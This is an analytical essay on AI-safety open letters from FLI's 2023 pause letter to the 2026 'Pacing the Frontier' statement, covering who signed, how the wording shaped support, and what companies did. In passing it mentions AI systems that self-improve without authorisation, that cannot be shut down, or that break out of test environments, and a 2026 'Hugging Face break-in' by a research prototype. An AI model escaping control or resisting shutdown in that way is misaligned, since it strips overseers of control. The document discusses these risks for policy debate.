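FLI asked for less than the letter's own principle implied. If nobody should build a powerful system until they are confident that it is safe, a pause should last until they are. FLI proposed a minimum of six months and did not say what should happen if the protocols were still unfinished by then. In its FAQ, it conceded that the necessary coordination would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and hoped that the proposal would channel political will in the meantime. Six months was therefore time to start the work, and FLI never presented it as an estimate of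 how long it would take to make AI safe.

### Who signed, and who did not

More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by 29 March, when it became widely known. They included Bengio, Russell, Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. FLI's FAQ, which it kept updating, listed over 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories. The total passed 30,000 by September 2023 and stood at 31,810 in August 2026, so nearly all of them signed in the first six months.

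Most of the people who could have carried out the pause did not sign the letter. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune (2023) reported the launch, and a day later Fortune noted that nobody from OpenAI had signed. In May, Altman and Hassabis signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk (Goudarzi, 2023), but it did not ask them to stop anything.

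Somebody forged Altman's signature on the March letter. FLI let people sign through an online form, and pranksters added names after the text leaked on social media before the press embargo ended. Early readers saw Altman and Bill Gates near the top of the list, so it looked as if Altman wanted his own company to stop training its next model. Anthony Aguirre of FLI told Pirate Wires, for *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, that both signatures were fake and that FLI had removed them and tightened its checks, but Altman's name appeared again afterwards. Other false signatories included the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. LeCun publicly opposed the letter.

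FLI said within days that every name at the top of the list was now genuine, but by then newspapers were reporting the forgeries alongside the warning. The organisers could have avoided this by checking each name before displaying it. The mistake was harmful because many readers had only the signatories' reputations by which to judge the claims.

### What the signatories expected

For a course paper, *Why They're Worried*, MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) tried to learn what the genuine signatories had meant by signing. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and nearly every early signatory from MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions. They interviewed 21 signatories, and others answered through an online form. The participants came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.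 The paper was not peer-reviewed, though the interviewees approved how it represented them.

Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, did not believe any signatory had expected one. More of them wanted a pause than expected one. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist in Vancouver, thought it would be wise to "give everybody a chance to breathe a bit", and many others sympathised. But more than a few thought a six-month pause was unrealistic or even the wrong step. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University disagreed with both the request and the reasons for it. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signatory had not read the whole text. Struckman and Kupiec use phrases like "almost none" and "more than a few" instead of percentages, which suits a sample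 this small.

These people signed because they all thought AI companies were moving too fast and wanted somebody to notice. Some hoped to give companies an excuse to be careful. Reiner believed companies had slowed down, though he admitted nobody could know. Others, such as Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, had regulators in mind. Winfield said regulators would make a difference but a thousand signatures would not. Many wanted to reach the public. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement from many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

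Only a few shared FLI's focus on existential risk. One was James Koppel, who trains software engineers and thought that even a one per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build anything more powerful than GPT-4. The others worried more about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few companies.

The sample has obvious biases. People who answered a student's email about the letter may have had more complicated feelings about it than those who didn't reply. FLI had also personally invited the early signatories, so they may differ from the tens of thousands who later signed online. Most of the dated conversations took place in late April and early May, when it was clear that no pause was coming, and some participants may have remembered their hopes as lower than they had been. Hindsight can hardly explain why Vardi disagreed with nearly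 every line of the letter, though, and the number of early signatures overstates how many of those signatories supported a six-month pause.

### Present harms and hype

The first reference in FLI's letter was to "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper that warned that large language models repeat the prejudices in their training data and produce fluent text without understanding it. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, objected to how FLI had used it. Mitchell told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

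Their joint reply appeared on 31 March on the website of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded. DAIR (2023) accused FLI of addressing none of the harms that AI was already causing. It named worker exploitation, mass data theft, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. It blamed FLI's priorities on longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the distant future should weigh heavily in decisions now. It called for rules requiring companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products did, and for the people most affected, such as migrants, gig workers and artists, to have a say in those rules.

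FLI replied in its FAQ that the two kinds of concern were compatible, and pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act and other measures against present harms. The accusation that it had addressed none of these harms goes too far, because FLI had asked about propaganda and lost jobs, and had requested liability rules and watermarks, which the four critics had also recommended. But the critics had a good case against the pause itself. FLI exempted products already on sale, so even full compliance would have let every harm on the critics' list continue. The critics also claimed that talk of catastrophe distracts people from those harms. Researchers have since tested this claim in experiments.

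Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who later wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, made a related criticism that week. They thought FLI had chosen the speculative version of each risk. On misinformation, for example, FLI worried about deliberate propaganda, but they saw more danger in ordinary people relying on chatbots that get facts wrong.

Several of these critics also accused FLI of hype. They argued that writing of "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what the products could do and so helped the companies sell them. DAIR added that such language shifts responsibility from the builders to the machine. FLI answered that AI systems already matched people at a wide variety of tasks and that it knew of no barrier to further improvement. It admitted that it might be wrong, but argued that the consequences would be profound if it was right. It also gave examples that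 did not depend on future progress, such as a 2022 demonstration by researchers that a model for designing drugs could propose chemical weapons.

FLI's side was partly right about the direction of AI but expected progress too soon. GPT-4 could not have carried out an attack like the one on Hugging Face in 2026, but its successors could. FLI president Max Tegmark told Semafor's Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that leaders in the field now spoke of artificial general intelligence arriving in one or two years. Two years later, in September 2025, there was still nothing that most researchers would call artificial general intelligence.

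### Would six months have helped?

Mitchell also complained to Reuters that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". FLI suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a stand-in for power and pausing every run above some threshold, but it did not propose a number. OpenAI had refused to disclose how much computation it used to train GPT-4, so outsiders could not have set the threshold precisely at GPT-4's level.

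Verification would have been just as difficult. In 2023 no government required companies to report large training runs, and an inspector would have had no list of data centres to visit. FLI knew this, since it asked for oversight and tracking of large pools of computing power. But it listed tracking among the measures to develop in parallel with the pause, although a verifiable pause would have needed it from the first day. Tegmark argued in September that verification was feasible, because the largest computing facilities use megawatts of electricity and satellites can spot them. He was probably right that governments could find the buildings, but a satellite image does not show whether the computers inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

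Other opponents asked who would gain from a pause. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, a post on the blog of the computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis, pointed out that the request applied mainly to OpenAI and would give its competitors, including organisations whose staff had signed, time to catch up. Musk attracted the most suspicion. His foundation was FLI's largest listed donor in 2021, with about 3.5 million euros, and he had registered a new AI company, xAI, less than two weeks before the date on the letter. These interests gave opponents an easy reason to dismiss the letter, although they don't show whether it was right, and Bengio and Russell had no comparable stake.

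The same worry applied to countries, since a Western pause might help China. FLI replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, but so short a pause also limited what anyone could accomplish during it. The institutions FLI listed would have taken years to build, and if it had asked for a pause that long, it would have needed a better answer to the concern about rivals.

### Did it ask for too little?

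Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refused to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and was "asking for too little". In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in *TIME* on 29 March, he wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none and that he respected those who had signed (Yudkowsky, 2023). FLI's letter discussed AI that could compete with people, but he thought the key issue was what would happen once AI was smarter than people. He expected such AI to kill everyone unless researchers first solved problems that might take decades.

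He therefore called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. States would shut down the big computing clusters, track sales of specialised chips, and limit the computation anyone could use for training, lowering the limit over time. He wrote that they should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and that the nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. He knew this was far outside normal politics, but he argued that people hearing about the danger for the first time deserve to know what it would take to avert it, and that governments would never take such steps if advocates kept describing milder ones.

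Yudkowsky had noticed that FLI's request fell short of its own rule. Anyone who really expected to lose control of civilisation would want a pause longer than six months. But FLI had practical reasons to ask for less. Koppel agreed with much of Yudkowsky's diagnosis but signed the letter, and told the MIT students that it was meant to get as many people as possible to support some common ground. Vardi and Winfield would probably not have signed a call for airstrikes. FLI gained a larger coalition by asking for less, but the companies still did not pause.

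### What the companies did

No major developer announced a pause. Gizmodo (2023) found that the industry had sped up in the six months after the letter. OpenAI released newer models, Meta and Amazon shifted more resources to AI, and almost every startup connected to technology was trying to add a chatbot to its plans. In July, Meta released Llama 2, a model that anyone could download and adapt.

It is less clear whether the companies broke the letter's literal terms, because FLI had asked only for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In April Altman told an audience at MIT that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, but also that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. OpenAI, which had the most powerful model, may therefore have stayed within the terms for part of the six months, though for its own reasons. Google broke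 them by training Gemini, which it announced in May. When it presented the model in December, it claimed that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most of the standard tests it reported. Anthropic made a similar claim for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, less than a year after the letter.

Tegmark's explanation, given to The Guardian (2023), was that many corporate leaders had told him privately they wanted a pause but were caught in a race to the bottom, and that "no company can pause alone". Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, had told the MIT students much the same in the spring, saying that the companies did not trust each other to stop. The executives' private remarks are weak evidence of what they would have done, since agreeing with Tegmark committed them to nothing. Still, the explanation fits what happened. FLI had hoped that a public request would reassure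 each company that its rivals would pause too, but it could not offer that assurance while OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had not agreed to anything.

The closest companies came to adopting the letter's idea was promising to pause under certain conditions. On 19 September 2023, three days before the six months were up, Anthropic published a policy under which it would stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind the models' capabilities. Other developers later made comparable promises, but nobody has shown that the letter prompted them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that reviewers for FLI's own July 2026 safety index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, though Anthropic still received the best grade, a C+.

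### How FLI judged the result

By September 2023 Tegmark was calling the letter a success. He told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause. His main goal, he said, had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, because many feared being called Luddites. He cited US Senate hearings and the coming British summit on AI safety as signs that this had worked.

Making the subject respectable was probably one of FLI's original aims rather than one Tegmark chose afterwards, but his account leaves out another aim, which failed. FLI wrote in its March FAQ about building political will, and the early signatories told Struckman and Kupiec that spring that they had signed to get attention. But FLI also wrote in the FAQ that its "central hope" was for the companies to pause and coordinate, and the letter itself doesn't mention making the subject respectable.

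The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) collected comments from prominent signatories. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and FLI, said he had supported the letter to publicize experts' fears and see how people would respond, and he found the public's response "mindblowing". The psychologist Gary Marcus saw "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action" and pointed out that no new laws had passed. Aguirre, by then FLI's executive director, said that the steering wheel and brakes for AI did not yet exist.

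Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, told Axios for *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) that the letter's authors were "virtue signaling", as if only they cared about humanity, and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. Hoffman's company was building large models, so he had an interest in the outcome. Altman and Hassabis signed the extinction statement two months after the letter, which suggests that developers were still willing to endorse a warning, even if not a pause.

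On the letter's first anniversary, FLI celebrated a year of "unprecedented momentum and progress" on social media, according to its newsletter (Future of Life Institute, 2024). In an essay FLI also published, *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) wrote that the companies "have not paused" and had, if anything, sped up. He welcomed government action, including an American executive order, the Bletchley summit and the EU's AI Act, but said that the most powerful systems were still largely ungoverned. The two assessments can both be true, since FLI was celebrating progress by governments rather than companies. In October 2025, The Decoder likewise wrote in *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* that the letter had no effect on the industry's pace.

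Aguirre also changed his mind about whom to ask. In 2023 FLI had appealed to the laboratories first, and to governments only if the laboratories failed to act. A year later he wrote that the developers had shown they were mainly committed to speed and competitive advantage, and that lawmakers would have to impose safety from outside. FLI's next major appeal, in 2025, also dropped the six-month limit. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe.

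## How does the wording of a statement decide who signs it?

In May 2023, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis signed a warning about extinction from AI, though they had not signed FLI's pause letter two months earlier. The warning made a more frightening claim about their companies' technology than the letter did, but it was easier to sign because it contained no specific request.

The stronger or more specific a statement's demands, the fewer people with power over the outcome will sign it. This is partly because signatories have to accept the whole text, so each extra claim gives somebody a reason to refuse. Suppose a statement makes five claims, and 80 per cent of the people its organiser hopes to recruit would accept each one. If objections to the different claims are unrelated, only about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) will accept all five. A commenter in *Statement on AI Extinction*, a discussion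 of the 2023 warning on the forum LessWrong, thought that saying little had been essential to getting such an impressive list of signatories.

Who signs also depends on what the request would make them give up, and the people who could carry it out are often the ones who would lose most. A retired president gives up nothing by calling for a ban on superintelligence, but the head of a company trying to build it would have to abandon the company's plans.

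### Five statements compared

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published the extinction warning on 30 May 2023 with more than 350 signatories, as Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. The next major texts came more than two years later. One was the Global Call for AI Red Lines, announced during the UN General Assembly. Its press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), counted more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations. By July 2026 the campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, listed over 300 people and 90 organisations.

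The Future of Life Institute launched its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition, a month after the Red Lines campaign, with the support of more than 800 public figures, according to Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban*. By July 2026 the statement's counter showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a copy of the petition run by the campaign group Ekō. In March 2026 a coalition of unions, religious groups and campaigners issued *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). "Pacing the Frontier" followed on 28 July. It had 1,134 signatories that evening, when a programmer known as akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of its list, *Pacing the Frontier*.

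| Statement | Organiser | Ask | Signatures | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on AI Risk, 30 May 2023 | CAIS | None | More than 350 at launch | Meta's leaders |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, 22 September 2025 | CeSIA, The Future Society and a Berkeley research centre | Governments should agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026 | 200+ people and 70 organisations at launch; 300+ and 90+ by July 2026 | Chief executives of the leading American AI companies |
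| Statement on Superintelligence, 22 October 2025 | FLI | A prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | 800+ public figures at launch; 71,390 people by July 2026 | Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | A coalition that includes FLI | Keep humans in charge of AI | 42 organisations on its website | All the frontier AI companies |
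| Pacing the Frontier, 28 July 2026 | Company employees, with Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI | The US government should support work on tools for pacing AI | 1,134 at launch; nearly 1,400 later | Staff of xAI; Altman, Hassabis and Mark Zuckerberg at launch |

The signature counts are not a sound way to rank the texts, because the rules on who could sign differed. Anyone could sign FLI's statement online. CAIS and the Red Lines organisers wanted people of some standing and checked each name, and only employees of frontier AI companies could sign "Pacing the Frontier". The last column is more informative, because it shows that the chief executives who signed a sentence requesting no action did not sign a call for a prohibition.

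Following individuals from one text to the next is a better test, because it holds the person constant. Yann LeCun, a sceptic about existential risk, agreed to the Asilomar principles of 2017, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, an introductory page. Neither he nor the other leaders of Meta, where he was then chief AI scientist, signed the extinction warning. Amodei signed the warning in 2023 and "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026, but not the call for a prohibition in between.

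Dean Ball, a policy writer, called FLI's 2025 statement counterproductive and silly, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*. Ball thought that without global coordination somebody would build superintelligence as soon as it became possible, and that a global body strong enough to stop everyone would itself be dangerous. He said any concrete version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". Nine months later, by then at OpenAI, he signed "Pacing the Frontier". He wrote that he didn't know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

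The wording may not explain everything, because Ball had changed employers between the two texts and news of the Hugging Face break-in had come out only days before the letter appeared. But he judged both texts by how someone would carry them out, and only the second left that question open for the signatories to work on.

### The extinction warning, phrase by phrase

CAIS's 22-word statement begins with "mitigating", which leaves signatories free to choose how they would reduce the danger. A company that does some safety research while it trains larger models can claim to be mitigating the risk already. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who all signed it, would have had more trouble signing a statement that called for "preventing" the risk, and could hardly have signed one that called for "halting" AI development.

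The strong part of the CAIS statement is the phrase "the risk of extinction". CAIS gave no probability, no date and no account of how AI might kill everyone, so people who put the chance at one in a hundred could sign alongside people who thought it more likely than not. The phrase still kept out those who considered the danger imaginary or a distraction from present harms. Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert who signed, later wrote something close to a retraction on his blog, according to the LessWrong discussion. He explained that he had concentrated on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, not on the word "extinction". If an expert can overlook the main word in a text this short, organisers should be careful about what they infer from signatures on longer ones.

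The phrase "from AI" could refer to future superintelligence or to terrorists who use a chatbot to design a virus, so developers and pandemic researchers could each sign with a different danger in mind.

The CAIS statement's phrase "should be a global priority" assigns no task to anyone, and the statement mentions no law, company or government. CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, told *The New York Times* that CAIS had not wanted to push for "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", according to techyes' *Ai risk warning 22 word statement*. He had just seen people who accepted the danger reject the pause letter because of the remedy it proposed.

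The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement places AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Because of the word "alongside", experts on those risks could sign without conceding that AI was more urgent than their own subject. The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology among the signatories, along with AI professors from Chinese universities. It also notes that Meta's leaders had not signed.

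In the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk*, CAIS said it hoped to open up discussion and to create common knowledge of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. Common knowledge is something everyone knows, and knows that everyone else knows too. In a comment on *Statement on AI Extinction* at the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader who had signed the pause letter said they preferred parts of this approach. CAIS had a short list of public figures to verify, and critics had only one claim to argue about.

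Others doubted the signatories' motives. The Los Angeles Times asked in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the warning was a marketing ploy. The suspicion was reasonable, since the executives had promised nothing and an extinction warning makes a product sound powerful. But it cannot explain the many academics who signed with nothing to sell, and it assumes that a product's potential to kill people would attract customers and regulators.

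### Strong requests and broad coalitions

The Red Lines organisers asked for more than CAIS had. They wanted governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". They attracted signatories by not specifying the red lines. They explain on the campaign's website that they do not endorse any specific red lines because scientists and diplomats should define them together.

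The call's website gives examples of bans that the drafters kept out of the statement, such as bans on AI systems that can significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation and on systems that people cannot shut down immediately after losing control of them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the call, and his company plans to automate much of its own research. He might have agreed to those two bans, but he would have had to think about how they applied to his own work.

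The choice of addressee also affected who signed. The organisers had asked governments to act, so company employees could sign without accepting a new duty. Along with Pachocki, the signatories included an OpenAI co-founder, a Google DeepMind scientist and Anthropic's chief information security officer. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, signed as an organisation. Most of the politicians who would have had to negotiate the agreement did not sign. The 11 heads of state and ministers whom the organisers mention had all left office, though a few serving legislators signed.

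FLI's Statement on Superintelligence makes the strongest request of the four statements specific enough to compare, and its signatories span the widest political range. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex among the signatories. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

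A strong demand can bring together people who agree on little else, as long as they don't have to give anything up. FLI made its statement easier to sign by praising "innovative AI tools" in the preamble and limiting the prohibition to systems that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. People who use AI every day could support that, as could people who thought such systems were decades away. FLI's polling found that 64 per cent of respondents agreed with the position and 5 per cent favoured the status quo, though an organisation's poll about its own campaign deserves some caution.

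One reader of Mowshowitz's post thought that FLI should also have called for a ban on artificial general intelligence, since developers could turn it into superintelligence by adding hardware. Another replied that there wasn't enough agreement for that yet, and that the statement had a narrower purpose. The first reader was probably right about the technology, but the narrower definition allowed people to sign who wanted human-level AI but nothing more capable.

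Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed, imagined that FLI had added the two conditions as a compromise to attract people like Ball. But Ball said he would have kept quiet about a permanent ban, and that he objected to "until proven safe" because he could not see how research would continue under it. Mowshowitz doubts that Ball would have kept quiet. If Ball was right about himself, a qualification can put off the people it is meant to attract, because it gives them something specific to examine.

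The coalition behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration reached furthest beyond the AI industry. Its 42 organisations include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the technology institute of the union federation AFL-CIO, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. FLI, ControlAI and PauseAI are also on the list, but no frontier developer is. The aim of keeping humans in charge of AI is broad enough to appeal to both a teacher worried about her job and a pastor worried about children using chatbots. Unlike an individual scientist, these organisations have members who vote and whom they can ask to write to legislators, though they have no say over how companies train models.

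### "Pacing the Frontier", clause by clause

"Pacing the Frontier" was meant to be an actual request from employees of competing companies, including the people in charge. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz analyses the letter's text and replies to a harsher reading by Nate Soares of MIRI. Mowshowitz endorses the letter and Soares thinks it understates the danger, so neither is neutral, but they mostly agree on what the wording was meant to do.

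The opening sentence describes a "dramatically better future" as possible but "not guaranteed". The drafters left out extinction and every other bad outcome. That suited signatories like Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta who thinks good outcomes are the most likely. Soares compared this wording to engineers announcing that a bridge could improve commutes while they disagreed about how likely it was to collapse. Mowshowitz also found this the softest sentence and wished it were stronger.

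The statement then warns that leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", so signatories need only accept that the companies believe this. But they must themselves agree that there is "a real risk" of capabilities accelerating beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Soares called this passage solid. It gives no date, which made it acceptable both to Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who mentioned experts who find an intelligence explosion plausible within two years, and to Michael Tontchev of Meta, who expects superhuman AI in three to ten years.

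The fourth sentence is the most heavily hedged: industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time". A person can agree with this without believing that anyone will need the time or should take it. The extra time would be for addressing emerging risks, developing security measures and strengthening oversight. Soares complained that "emerging risks" has two meanings. He suspected that readers would think of models that break out of test environments, while some signatories meant AI that replaces humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is deliberately ambiguous and thinks that was the right choice.

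Soares proposed replacing the whole sentence with one about an option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz preferred that version but thought the word "stop" would have lost it a lot of signatures.

The drafters then explained that companies do not slow down because every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to do so alone. On this account nobody is to blame, and a chief executive could sign without admitting a mistake or promising to hold back. The word "pace" also made the statement easier to sign. Mowshowitz writes that opponents had used the 2023 pause letter for years to mock anyone who worried about advanced AI. Pacing can include slowing down, but people can support it without wanting a halt.

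A short reference to work "already underway to monitor frontier model releases" comes before the request. Soares took it as pretending that someone had the situation under control. Mowshowitz has the better explanation, that the drafters were presenting the request to the White House as an extension of its own policy. The Trump administration had spent the previous two months restricting and selectively releasing frontier models (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

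The signatories ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing "the frontier of automated AI development". Support could mean anything from a speech to billions of dollars. The drafters did not mention China, a treaty or a new agency, and they left open who would decide to use the tools. They also limited the request to automated development, which leaves out companies that sell or use existing models. Lauren Deason, a machine learning engineer at Meta, signed but said people would need much more clarity about what the ability to pace meant.

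Mowshowitz places the letter on the "Pareto frontier", meaning that the drafters could not have said more without losing signatories, or gained signatories without saying less. Nobody can check this, because nobody circulated a second version, but some signatories' comments suggest that he is roughly right. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted because he is deeply wary of how any government might use such powerful technology. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that pacing will be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good. Neither seems likely to have signed Soares's sentence.

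### A request for tools, reported as a request to slow down

Several things would have to happen before this request led to a slowdown. The US government would have to support the effort, other governments would have to join it, and the participants would have to invent tools that work. Then somebody would have to decide to use the tools, and the companies would have to comply.

Most journalists reported this correctly in the body of their articles. Nolan wrote that the signatories were not asking any company to slow down now. She quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories and said "they don't want a pause". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* said the signatories wanted the ability to brake if necessary.

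Press coverage often made the letter sound stronger than it was. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) presented it as part of the momentum for "an AI pause or pacing mechanism", two things the drafters had tried to keep apart. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* said that the letter was not a call to stop. But it ended by quoting Leo Gao of OpenAI, who said that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", and described this as the solution central to the whole letter. This was Gao's own opinion, which many of the other signatories had not endorsed.

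Critics also argued against a slowdown that the signatories had not requested. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves. His question is a reason to make the effort international, as the signatories wanted, though it is unclear whether China would take part. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that the companies "could just stop". He was right that companies can do some things alone. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI deactivated the research prototype involved and restricted access to it, according to Nolan. The drafters answered that no company can slow the whole frontier this way.

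A third group of critics suspected established companies of using safety to keep out competitors. The Next Web pointed out that this charge came without proof. The vague wording also made the charge hard to answer, because the text did not show whether the eventual tools would favour large companies or restrain them.

### What the signatories meant

Seventy of the 1,134 people on the first day's list added public comments, which are the best evidence of how far people who signed the same wording agreed with each other. David Clyde, who works on training at OpenAI, was afraid of every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Dawn Song, a vice-president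 at Meta, called pacing a potentially extreme measure that people might never need but could not safely invent during a crisis.

They disagreed about governments too. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped that developers would start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Dylan Moore of OpenAI insisted that the United States should keep its lead, while Michael Thiessen of Google wanted to work with China. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that slowing down should mean moving more effort into safety research, not doing less research overall.

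The people who commented may hold stronger opinions than those who only signed. Most employees neither signed nor commented. Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reproduces, divided the number of signatories by the number of employees on LinkedIn and got 9.8 per cent for Anthropic, 3.3 per cent for OpenAI and 1.9 per cent for Google and DeepMind, or about 4 per cent overall. Those who didn't sign were not necessarily opposed, because the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior staff and the list was only a day old. The names carry more weight than the percentages suggest, but journalists who wrote that the industry had spoken were generalising from a small, well-connected minority, nearly half of it from one company.

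Almost a quarter of the signatories, 267 people, were anonymous. Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the letter, so fear of their employer doesn't fully explain why people at those companies signed anonymously. Some may have wanted to avoid attention from the public or from future employers.

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter in different terms. Anthropic said, in an endorsement quoted by Mowshowitz, that its own research on recursive self-improvement pointed to the need for tools to pace the frontier. OpenAI said that "at some point in the future" AI development might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. FLI had quoted the same "at some point" from OpenAI in its pause letter three years earlier. OpenAI was now willing to endorse a public letter on the subject, but it still put the need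 for pacing in the future.

Meta took no such position. Its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the letter on the same day that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival companies' discussion of AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", The Next Web reported. The number of signatories kept rising anyway, and the programmer Simon Willison found 1,324 a few days after the launch.

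### Does a text that everyone can sign commit anyone?

A sceptic can object that if Hadfield and Carroll can both sign a text, a government learns almost nothing from it about what either would accept. Signatories can also point to their names later, whatever they did in the meantime. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the extinction warning and kept building more capable models, which was consistent with what they had signed. Soares made a related complaint about "Pacing the Frontier". He was glad it existed, but said that people would consider such a response laughably negligent in any mature engineering field that puts lives at risk.

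Ball saw a similar weakness in FLI's statement, which asked for much more. He argued that people may agree that nobody should build unsafe superintelligence but disagree once someone explains how to stop it. On this view, vague statements postpone the argument and make support look larger than it is.

Defenders of vague statements reply that shared recognition of a problem has to come first. Scott Alexander, a blogger who answered Ball, thought that people could use a vague statement to establish that many of them care about a problem, and work out specific plans afterwards. FLI's Max Tegmark drew a comparison with child labour, saying that campaigners were right to demand a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered, correctly, that restrictions on child labour are far easier to carry out, but this doesn't affect Tegmark's argument about the order of the steps.

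David Krueger, a machine learning professor in Montreal, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that human extinction was taboo for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. People in that position cannot negotiate a policy, because they don't know who agrees with them. Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, said he signed "Pacing the Frontier" because he thought coordination would become possible once people in China and the United States, and at the various companies, could see that the others also wanted to slow down.

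Mowshowitz and Kokotajlo had both followed these companies for years, yet that letter changed their views. Mowshowitz took it as strong evidence that support was greater than he had thought, and Kokotajlo raised his published estimates of how likely the world was to choose a safer path. If they had underestimated the support, officials in Washington probably had too.

*Statement on AI Extinction* supports both sides. A later reviewer credited it with making the subject respectable, and almost always included it in talks to business leaders and government officials. But it committed its signatories to nothing, as the sceptics say. "Pacing the Frontier" supports the reply to the sceptics somewhat better, because Amodei had signed only a warning in 2023 and now joined a request to a government. However, three years of progress in AI and the Hugging Face break-in may have influenced him more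 than the 2023 warning did.

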